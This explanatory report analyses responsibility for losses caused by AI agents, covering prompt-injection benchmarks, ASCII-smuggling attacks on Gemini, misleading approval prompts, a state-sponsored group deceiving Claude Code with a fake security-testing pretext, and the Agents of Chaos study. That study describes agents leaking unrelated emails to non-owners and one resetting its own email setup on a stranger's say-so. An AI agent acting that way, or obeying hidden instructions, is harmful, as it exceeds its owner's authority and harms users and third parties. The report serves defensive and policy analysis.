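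The email looks like an attack only if the reader knows that its claimed authority is false. OpenAI therefore doubts that filters can solve the problem, because spotting such an email is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It concludes that designers should limit the damage a successful deception can do.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to the worker, so a sensible employer sets rules for the worker and also uses software that caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. ChatGPT has a comparable control called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the model is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. Safe Url then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

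The comparison is a good argument for limiting an agent's authority. Employers have long used spending caps and second signatures to contain the damage when a clerk fails to recognise a fraud. The same controls work for an AI agent, even if nobody solves the underlying problem of deception.

The comparison with social engineering is a much worse guide to blame. An employer can train a deceived employee, who may remember the experience, and can discipline one who ignored the rules. A firm that buys an agent can write it better instructions but usually cannot retrain the model. The model developer decides how the model learns to treat outside text, and the vendor decides which tools and checks surround it. In the ordinary case of a deceived clerk, no supplier has either role.

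Prompt injection also differs from deceiving people in scale. A trick that works on one accounts clerk may fail on the next, but thousands of firms may run copies of the same model, and an attacker can test a text on their own copy before sending it to anyone. The same text won't succeed every time, as OpenAI's 50% figure shows, but sending it again takes almost no effort. An attack developed against one model can also work on others. When Anthropic tested several Claude models in September 2026 with attacks first developed against an older one, a few still worked on each of the newer models with the safeguards off. The developer and the vendor are therefore better placed than any single customer to find and correct a weakness.

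In variant C, the fraudster deceived only the agent, so the comparison also does not show that the user was deceived. This brings the question of responsibility back to the people who gave the agent its powers.

OpenAI advises users to limit an agent's access, give it specific instructions and read confirmations carefully, but concedes that this may not prevent every injection. The advice is reasonable, but a user can follow it and still lose money. For example, an employee might tell an agent to "pay the invoices that came in this week". That is fairly specific, but if the agent doesn't ask for confirmation, the employee has nothing to check. OpenAI also pays researchers who find new prompt injection attacks on its products, so it treats at least some of these attacks as problems for the vendor to fix.

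### How often injection works

The best models of 2026 resist most of the injections that testers try. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI agents with injected text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 attacks that the organisers of one contest built from successful entries. The attacks cover 41 kinds of harmful behaviour by agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Gray Swan tested the model on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed.

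Anthropic's September test focused on web browsing. It used 110 environments in which the agent was certain to encounter an attack, and allowed ten attempts in each. Anthropic tested the models with its safeguards off, and again in "auto mode", which scans for injected text and uses a classifier to check the agent's actions.

*FrontierBreach*, a test by PromptArmor, which sells AI security, used long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor adapted the tasks from an existing benchmark and inserted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had discovered. The company reports results at "k=5", which apparently means five runs of each case.

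| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, for OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan, for OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Anthropic, browsing | Claude Fable 5.1, safeguards off | 2.64% of attempts |
| Anthropic, browsing | Claude Fable 5.1, auto mode | 0% |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
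| PromptArmor, office tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | Average of 21 models | 34.9% |

These figures are not directly comparable, partly because they count different things. Fable 5.1's 2.64% is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Those successes occurred in 10 of the 110 environments, so an attacker with ten tries got through in about 9% of them. PromptArmor's margins of error are also wide enough that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could be equally resistant.

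The choice of attacks also makes a large difference. In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, a far better result than Gray Swan's. The attacks came from an automated system introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), and OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models to resist injection. A model tends to do well against the kind of attacker it trained with. Repeated attempts also explain some of the gap. If 0.21% of attacks succeed and each attempt is independent, about 3% of attackers would succeed within 15 tries.

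The results for Claude Opus 5 were similar. The Decoder reported that no attack had succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's September test, attackers succeeded against it in 7 of 110 new environments with the safeguards off, and in none with auto mode on. A score of zero means that a particular set of attacks failed, and a better set may still succeed.

Anthropic's test also shows that an agent's resistance to injection can depend heavily on choices the customer never sees. When a safety filter stops Fable 5.1 from answering certain requests, the product passes the session to an older Claude model, so a customer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would not always be using it. Of the 29 attacks that succeeded with the injection safeguards off, 21 succeeded against these older models. Anthropic verified that all the successful attacks were in low-severity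 scenarios.

Newer models are not always more resistant to prompt injection than the ones they replace. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. The researchers complained that Anthropic reported this quietly under a reassuring headline, and they found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Resistance also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 that Anthropic has since replaced, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

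These percentages don't measure a given firm's chance of losing money. Gray Swan's attacks are stronger than average, because contestants had already made them work on some model. But the set of texts is fixed, and a determined criminal can adjust an attack to its target. Even a low success rate can be dangerous when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each fraudulent email had an independent 1% chance of success, a fraudster who sent 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one payment.

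The spread between models may matter more for responsibility than any single rate. PromptArmor's results run from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. A vendor that builds a payment agent on one of the weakest models has made a choice, so it cannot attribute all of the resulting risk to the nature of the technology, even if all language models can be confused.

### Who should act on the poisoned invoice?

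Under Microsoft's approach, variant C is mainly the vendor's responsibility. The agent performed a privileged action for the fraudster without any user having to click, so the vendor should treat the flaw as critical, fix it and publish an advisory. The vendor could not promise to make the model immune to prompt injection, but it could stop the agent from paying any account the firm had never paid before.

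Thacker would probably rename the report "unauthorised payment via AI agent" and examine the payment tool. His usual remedy is to have the user approve the action. If the vendor offered no approval step, it should add one. If the vendor offered one and the firm switched it off for payments up to $50,000, the firm should reconsider. The firm might object that it bought the agent to judge invoices on its own, which would bring the case close to Thacker's exception. But unlike the log reader, a payment agent has a tool that the vendor can restrict, and software can compare bank details without a person reading every invoice.

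Miessler would want the firm to list prompt injection among its risks whether or not the vendor issues a fix. Before the firm installed the agent, David C would have asked the vendor why an agent that reads strangers' email can also move money, and asked whoever owns the risk at the firm whether it could afford to lose $40,000 this way. He would expect the model developer to train the model so that attacks are less likely to work, but not to guarantee that they will fail.

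OpenAI's comparison leads to much the same controls. Few firms would let a new accounts clerk send $40,000 to an unfamiliar account because of one email, so the vendor should build spending limits and payee checks into the agent, and the firm should use them. The employee asked for the week's invoices to be paid, which neither a clerk's manager nor an agent's vendor could reasonably have told them not to do.

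All of these views support some restriction on payments, so the choice between them makes little difference to the repair. The choice matters more to other firms that use the same agent, because they may receive a warning only if the vendor calls the incident a vulnerability.

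## What if the person giving the instructions was allowed to give them?

In variant B of the $40,000 loss, the instruction comes from an employee whom the firm has told the agent to obey, unlike a prompt injection, which comes from someone with no right to instruct it. Login checks and injection filters therefore don't detect a problem, and people tend to simply call this "misuse".

Misuse by an authorised user covers at least three situations. A dishonest insider uses the agent to do something he has authority to do, but for a wrongful purpose, as when an employee authorised to pay suppliers pays himself. An overreaching user gets the agent to do something he isn't allowed to do, as when the employee in the earlier example asks it for everyone's salary. A hostile customer signs up for a vendor's agent and uses it against outsiders.

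### Did the agent have more permissions than the person asking?

In the salary example, the agent had permission to open the personnel database and the employee did not. This mismatch is an authorisation flaw, a failure in the rules about who may do what, even if the employee was merely curious and did not know he was asking for too much.

The dishonest insider gains no permissions from the agent. He could have made the same payment by logging in to the bank himself, so the agent only saved him time. The hostile customer gains none either, because neither he nor the agent has a right to enter the victim's computers. The agent may still give him speed and skill, which can be very dangerous.

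The answer affects who can do something about the problem. Making the software check the requester's own rights before the agent acts can usually fix an authorisation flaw. Any rule strict enough to stop a dishonest insider would also stop honest colleagues from doing their jobs, so his employer has to rely on second signatures, audits and the threat of dismissal. A hostile customer's victims usually don't know he exists, so the company that supplies the agent or runs its model may be the only one able to notice him in time.

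The test is harder to apply when a task has many steps. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes two agents that each take data from a different source and a third that combines the data for a user. The user may be entitled to see both sources but not what they reveal together. For example, a manager might be allowed to see her department's total pay before and after a new colleague joined, but not the colleague's salary, which an agent could work out by subtracting one total from the other. Permissions can also change while an agent is working. An employee might resign before an agent has finished carrying out his request.

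These failures don't require an attacker. Tallam argues that they would remain even if developers solved prompt injection completely, because they come from stale records, changes in team membership and badly configured chains of agents. Tallam works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells an AI platform to companies and could benefit from the conclusion that access control needs its own infrastructure. But the argument holds up regardless, because an agent that never obeys strangers can still give colleagues more than they are entitled to.

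### Agents that obeyed people who did not own them

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when several people can talk to them. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own isolated virtual machine, and connected them to email and to Discord, a chat service. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks in February 2026 and tried to make them fail.

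The agents did most of what non-owners asked. Two of them, Mira and Doug, ran commands and listed, created and transferred files for a researcher without involving their owner. Another researcher accused an agent called Ash of breaching his privacy, told it time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 email records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.

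Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the team had planted sensitive details. It refused a direct request for the social security number in one email. When the researcher asked for the email itself, Jarvis provided it without redacting the social security number, a bank account number or medical information.

In another case, a non-owner asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked for confirmation twice, but only from the non-owner. She agreed, and the reset left Ash without email access until the owner reinstalled the setup by hand. The email containing the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

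The agents refused some requests. They wouldn't transfer their configuration files, and Doug wouldn't arrange a meeting between its owner and a researcher it found suspicious, although it gave away the owner's private email address in the process. The refusals seem to have depended more on whether a request looked harmful than on whether the person was entitled to make it. This protects a mailbox poorly, because a request to see some emails looks much the same whether or not the emails belong to the person asking.

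Shapira and colleagues were looking for individual failures and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They gave the agents unrestricted use of the shell, and they describe the system they tested as early in its development. Newer models may well be more suspicious. But even a more capable model can't work out who may read the payroll without a reliable record of who is asking and what that person may see.

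### Why a shared agent makes everyone equally powerful

An agent usually signs in to the email service, the file store and the bank with a single set of credentials. Those services check only the agent's credentials, so the permissions of the person behind a request go unchecked unless someone has added a further check. Without one, everyone who can message the agent has all of its permissions in practice, which is why OpenClaw tells operators that the people on a gateway share its delegated authority. People with the fewest permissions of their own gain the most access. If the agent also acts on emails, anyone who knows its address may have the same access.

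Telling the model who everyone is helps only a little, because the model may not follow the rule and a name on a chat message is easy to fake. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority. It is better for ordinary code to attach the requester's verified identity to each tool call and refuse any call that person isn't allowed to make. Tallam cites a system by Palumbo and colleagues that enforces such policies outside the model and raised agents' compliance from 48% to 93%. By contrast, Tallam also cites a test in which the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, missed 81% of violations in deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

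The leaks in *Agents of Chaos* were authorisation flaws by this section's test, because the agents had the right to read the owners' mail and the researchers did not. It is less clear who was responsible for the flaws. OpenClaw's developers could point out that its documentation warns operators about shared authority and that the owners had let the researchers talk to the agents. Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards, and they leave the question open.

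The owner is the better candidate for responsibility when the vendor has stated plainly that it does not protect users from each other, because only the owner can then do so. The case against the vendor is stronger if it sells the agent for whole teams and advertises separate roles, because customers will reasonably assume that those roles restrict what each user can do.

### A customer who turns an agent on outsiders

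In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the attempts succeeded. The attackers had falsely told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing, and had divided the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work.

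Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated its extent for about ten days. During that time it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later expanded its systems for detecting similar activity. Nearly everything known publicly about the case comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked but had to admit that its product had helped a hostile group.

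A boundary test of the kind that OpenClaw and Nous Research use would probably find no vulnerability here. The attackers didn't need to break into Claude Code, because they had working accounts and used the product's ordinary functions. They were authorised only in that their accounts worked, since Anthropic's terms prohibit such attacks. Google uses the term "abuse risk" for the danger that people will use a working product to do harm. A patch and an advisory to operators, the usual response to a vulnerability, would have done little for the 30 organisations, most of which presumably didn't know that Claude Code had anything to do with them.

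Anthropic could see what was happening because Claude Code sends its requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. This lets the company look for patterns across accounts and close the ones it distrusts. The maintainers of OpenClaw can't monitor use in this way, because the software runs on the customer's own machine. If the customer also runs a downloaded model there, there may be no company that can detect the attack or ban the attacker. A duty to watch for hostile customers therefore makes most sense for whoever hosts the model.

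Even for a host, the duty can't be absolute. Companies pay security testers to attack their systems, and a tester may send an agent much the same instructions as a criminal would. A vendor that blocked all such instructions would take a useful tool away from defenders. It could instead ask for proof that the target's owner had agreed to the test, which would at least make it harder for a criminal to pose as a tester.

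The group ordered these intrusions, so there is little doubt that it was at fault. Fault is much harder to assign when an agent breaks into a system without being told to.

### Van Buren and the open gate

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who exceed their authorised access. Courts disagreed for years about whether the law covered people who had valid access but used it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled the main question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

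Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, but his department's policy allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It described the question as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that people either may or may not enter a particular part of a computer system, whatever their reason. The majority worried that the government's reading of the law would make criminals of employees who sent personal emails from a work computer against company policy.

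The ruling draws nearly the same line as the permissions test. A dishonest insider misuses access he was given, so the CFAA probably doesn't apply to him, but the laws against theft and fraud still do.

The overreaching user is a harder case. The gate to the personnel database was closed to him but open to the agent he was allowed to use. A prosecutor could argue that he used the agent to get around a closed gate, while his lawyer could reply that the employer opened the gate by giving him the agent. *Van Buren* doesn't settle this. The Court also left open whether only a technical barrier can close a gate, or whether a contract or written policy can too. That could decide the outcome in a small firm where only a rule in the handbook bars staff from the payroll.

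### When the user says yes and the website says no

*Van Buren* concerned one organisation's rules for its own database. But a shopping agent may have a customer's permission to use his account while the website's operator refuses it access.

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. When the user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate the site. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. Comet entered anyway, and did not send the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

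In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) argued that websites need this kind of transparency so they can monitor agents and restrict those that put customers' private data at risk. It sued Perplexity the following month under the CFAA and a similar Californian law, complaining that Perplexity's "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and of threatening users' freedom to choose an assistant.

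Amazon initially won a preliminary injunction from a federal district court on 9 March 2026. This temporary order would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the customers' permission made no difference. There was a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook shut out Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company.

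The injunction never stopped the Assistant, because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and then set it aside on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote for the court that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so the question was whether Perplexity used it to access Amazon's computers.

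Following *Van Buren*, the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of it. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back, and in the court's view this alone did not count as entry. The user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed there was access and mostly discussed whether it was authorised.

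Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping it, and he doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise people for using an agent to shop.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the case as the first to address this question. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort", and in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) he wrote that the appeals court appeared to agree. His criticism may be a little harsh, because Amazon had a reasonable argument that an agent which takes each step on instructions from its maker's servers is quite unlike a browser that fills in an address. The appeals court also said that no earlier case was a perfect match.

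The ruling also has limits. It concerned what Amazon was likely to prove on the evidence so far, and Smith wrote that a different record might show Perplexity had enough control over the Assistant to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. The reasoning also depends a good deal on where the software runs. A vendor whose agent operates a browser on the vendor's own servers would communicate with Amazon directly, so it might not get the same protection. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and it said Amazon could still use its terms of service to control what its users do.

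Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents and that the decision had weakened their right to do so, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

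That notice implies that if the customer is the one who enters the website, and has agreed to terms that exclude agents, the customer may be the one in breach. Few people who ask an assistant to shop for them will have considered this. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its own shoppers, but a supplier could be more willing to sue a business that sends an agent into its website.

The same reasoning would probably help Anthropic if a victim of the Claude Code attacks accused it of hacking. The agent ran for the attackers and at their direction, much as the Assistant ran for shoppers, so it was the attackers who gained access. That reasoning would not settle whether Anthropic had been careless, because the Ninth Circuit left claims of that kind undecided.

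### The employee who paid himself

In variant B, the firm had allowed the employee to order payments of up to $50,000 through the agent, and he ordered one of $40,000 to himself. The agent's permissions did not exceed his, so this is authorised misuse by a dishonest insider. The vendor has no flaw to fix and no reason to warn other customers. It could sensibly offer a rule that stops anyone from requesting a payment to his own account, but leaving it out does not break a security boundary.

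The answer would be different if the firm had never decided to let him make payments. Suppose the firm's arrangement with its bank allows only the owner and the bookkeeper to make payments, and the employee could order one only because he was in the staff chat with the agent. The agent's permissions would then exceed his, and the firm would have an authorisation flaw as well as a theft. If the agent was OpenClaw, the firm would have to fix the flaw itself by moving payments to a separate agent that only the owner and the bookkeeper can message. If the agent's vendor had promised that each employee could use only his own permissions, the vendor would have a vulnerability to fix.

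After *Van Buren*, the CFAA is unlikely to help the firm much in the original version of the case. The Act's fraud provision also requires access without authorisation or beyond it, and the employee was allowed to use the agent. The firm can still dismiss him, report the theft and sue for the money. If he has spent it, the firm bears the loss unless insurance covers it.

But the firm first has to prove that he gave the order, and the bank's records won't identify him. If the staff share one password for the agent's control page, the agent's records may not identify him either, and he can blame a colleague or hidden text in an invoice. The firm could counter the first excuse by giving each employee a separate login, and the second by logging the text that the model processes.

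## What if a person, rather than the agent, was deceived?

In variant D of the $40,000 loss, a fraudster deceives an honest employee into approving the payment. This differs from OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with social engineering, which was about deceiving a model.

Agents can be involved in such a fraud in different ways. A fraudster may trick someone who controls an agent and then use the agent's powers. Text hidden in an email may lead an agent to mislead its own user. Or a user may approve a harmful action because the approval prompt described it badly, or because they had already answered dozens of prompts that day. In each case, a person makes the last mistake and is easy to blame for it, even if they had little chance of avoiding it.

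### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance published its findings five days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attack began in June, when an engineer on the exchange's wallet team searched online for a developer tool and installed a copy that contained malware. Binance noticed, gave him a new machine and issued new credentials, but the attackers already knew what he worked on and with whom.

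Their next target was an engineer who was looking for a new job. In September, someone posing as a project director at a fictitious company wrote to him on a recruitment platform. After several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the interviewers asked him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transactions. They drained 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

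Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the attackers' use of their victim's AI was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says that "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so Segal has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. But his view fits Binance's timeline, in which the attackers spent months deceiving people before they used the AI tool.

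How to classify the tool's role depends on what the engineer was allowed to do without it. If he was allowed to change his colleagues' systems, the attackers gained his permissions when they took over his computer, and the tool may have worked as designed. If he wasn't, the tool had more permissions than he did, which would be an authorisation flaw that a dishonest engineer could have exploited without any fake interview.

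The engineer's mistake helped to cause the theft, but it is hard to say what he should have noticed. Segal points out that a normal coding interview also asks candidates to build something, run it on their own machine and bring in outside code. He doubts that anyone can offer a reliable way to spot a fake one. He advises running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. This would protect even an employee who suspected nothing.

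Segal also argues that blaming the employee can make the damage worse. Someone who suspects that an interview was fake can't report it without admitting to his employer that he was looking for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. Segal doesn't know whether this delayed anything at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who report such mistakes. If the promise leads people to report a few days earlier, it may be worth more to the company than the right to discipline them.

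Binance has pledged to cover all its customers' losses. Because it operated the AI tool and employed the engineers, customers did not have to work out whether the tool or the engineers had failed. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, according to Constantin.

### Gemini and the invisible text

The Binance attackers deceived a person to reach an AI tool. Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail showed with Gemini, Google's assistant, that an attacker can also reach a person through an AI tool. He reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*.

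The method, known as ASCII smuggling, uses characters that most programs do not display. A model can still read them, so an email or a calendar entry can contain text that the assistant processes but the user never sees. In one test described by Markopoulos, writing as vict0ni, the calendar showed an event called "Meeting", but Gemini told the invited user that the meeting was optional. Hidden text could also replace the description, the joining link and the organiser's details. One test invitation appeared to come from Barack Obama. The user did not have to accept an invitation for this to work, because Gemini also read unanswered ones.

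In another test, an invisible instruction led Gemini to recommend a potentially malicious website for discounted phones, as Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports. Two months earlier, Marco Figueroa had shown that text hidden in an email could make Gemini's summary of it include a false security alert, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025). Tom's Hardware noted that this worked only if the user asked for a summary.

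Google declined to treat FireTail's report as a security bug. According to FireTail, quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that taking action "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

FireTail tried the same technique on six assistants. It worked on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude resisted it. Infopackets attributes their resistance to input sanitisation, which means cleaning the text before the model processes it.

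Google had earlier accepted the underlying problem as a valid bug, according to the security researcher who reported Gemini's response to these characters in February 2024 (Embrace The Red, *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*). Models at that time were less capable and followed hidden instructions less often. By August 2025, newer models followed them frequently, and Google had still not fixed the cause. A later Embrace The Red post, *Antigravity Grounded!*, found the same weakness in Gemini 3.

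Google does not appear to have announced a fix since then, though it says it is continuously improving its office products' defences against hidden instructions in general. Gemini 4 may well behave differently from the models in these tests. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) reported that a related trick, which hides text inside an emoji, worked on Gemini and Grok but not on four other assistants. This is weaker evidence against Google, because Gemini could not read the hidden text until the testers explained how to decode it.

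Criminals have also begun to use the invisible characters. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used them, though not to instruct AI assistants.

### Is it "only" social engineering?

Google is right that a person takes the last step. Gemini displays a false message, but the user loses nothing until they believe it and follow a link or send money. A criminal could put the same message in an ordinary email, and email providers aren't generally expected to issue a security fix each time a customer is deceived.

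This comparison is imperfect because an ordinary fraudulent email looks like a message from a stranger. The recipient can judge the sender's address and the wording, and a spam filter can examine the same text. When Gemini repeats hidden text, the user sees an answer from his assistant in Google's interface, and nothing shows that an outsider wrote part of it. He could open the calendar entry and find that the details differ, but most people use an assistant to avoid that kind of checking.

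Google accepts responsibility for some deception that uses its name. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company's bounty programme for AI products covers certain phishing attacks that plant content on a Google-branded site without a "user-generated content" warning. This narrow rule would not cover FireTail's calendar tests, but the reason for it seems to apply to them, since people are more likely to trust a stranger's words when Google appears to have written them.

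Google's claim that a fix would not help users is the weakest part of its answer. A fix wouldn't stop fraudsters from lying in visible text, but it would remove a method of deception that users can't see. Jeremy Snider, FireTail's chief executive, made much the same point, and advised organisations to consider switching off Gemini's automatic access to email and calendars until Google acted. FireTail sells monitoring software and benefits from such warnings, but three of Google's competitors had already shown that an assistant could resist the attack. The invisible characters also have few ordinary uses apart from some flag emojis, so removing them should rarely affect legitimate text.

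Whether invisible text can cause harm only by deceiving the user also depends on what the assistant can do. Embrace The Red used invisible text to make Jules, Google's coding agent, add and run code that its user had not requested, without having to deceive the user. If Gemini can send emails or make purchases, the same invisible text could cause a loss before the user reads anything.

Google seems to treat an assistant that gives away a user's data as a more serious problem than one that persuades the user to give it away. In April 2025, the security company Tenable reported that a prompt injection could make Gemini's browsing tool leak a user's saved information and location. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google classified the report as an abuse risk, paid a bounty and blocked the leak. The distinction is reasonable for deciding which report is more urgent, but it is a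 poor reason to leave users exposed to deception, because Google can filter text that users cannot see.

It is harder to say whether Google should pay for a resulting loss. A user who sent money to a stranger because his assistant recommended a shop may have ignored other signs of fraud, and the seller is the main wrongdoer.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Many vendors rely on approval prompts to catch harmful actions, but the evidence suggests that people approve almost everything. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a 97% approval rate in its coding agent. An earlier figure from the company, discussed in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

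A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions are probably safe. A test in which Anthropic gave people dangerous commands to review is better evidence. They stopped 143 out of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and did not get worse over time.

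Anthropic used these results to justify a new default that makes its product more convenient. A classifier may also do worse on other cases, as Claude Code's permission system did in the test that Tallam cites. Still, the choice of commands does not easily explain the decline over a session, unless the later ones were much harder to recognise.

People may also stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide sensibly. For example, a prompt might show a short command that starts a script, but not what the script would do. These reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often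 approval prevents damage.

Some approval prompts mislead the user. *GhostApproval*, by the security company Wiz, describes an attack in which a file in a project points to a sensitive file elsewhere on the user's computer. Claude Code's model identified the real file in its reasoning, but the approval prompt showed only an edit to "project_settings.json". Wiz found variations of the problem in all six coding assistants it tested. It calls the problem an "informed consent bypass", because the user agrees to one change and the agent makes another.

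A fraudster who exploits such a prompt does not need to talk to the user, because the product itself displays the false description, much as Gemini displayed the false meeting details. Wiz classifies this as a user interface that misrepresents critical information, an established type of software weakness, so a vendor would struggle to dismiss it as the user's mistake.

### Does a click shift responsibility?

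An approval prompt records that a named person agreed to an action. After a loss, a vendor or employer can use that record to argue that someone else made the decision.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

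One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Early explanations focused on the operators' errors, but the control room was confusing. A light on the panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open and losing coolant. The operators did make mistakes, but better instruments would probably have prevented some of them.

A Claude Code user facing the prompt that Wiz describes is in much the same position. He approved the edit, but he had no reason to suspect that the prompt described the wrong file. A programmer who has answered 50 accurate prompts and doesn't read the next one is a less extreme case, because he could have read it. But the vendor built a system that depends on more attention than most people can sustain. If the vendor knows from its own tests that tired users stop about one dangerous command in 20, it can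 hardly count their approval as a strong safeguard.

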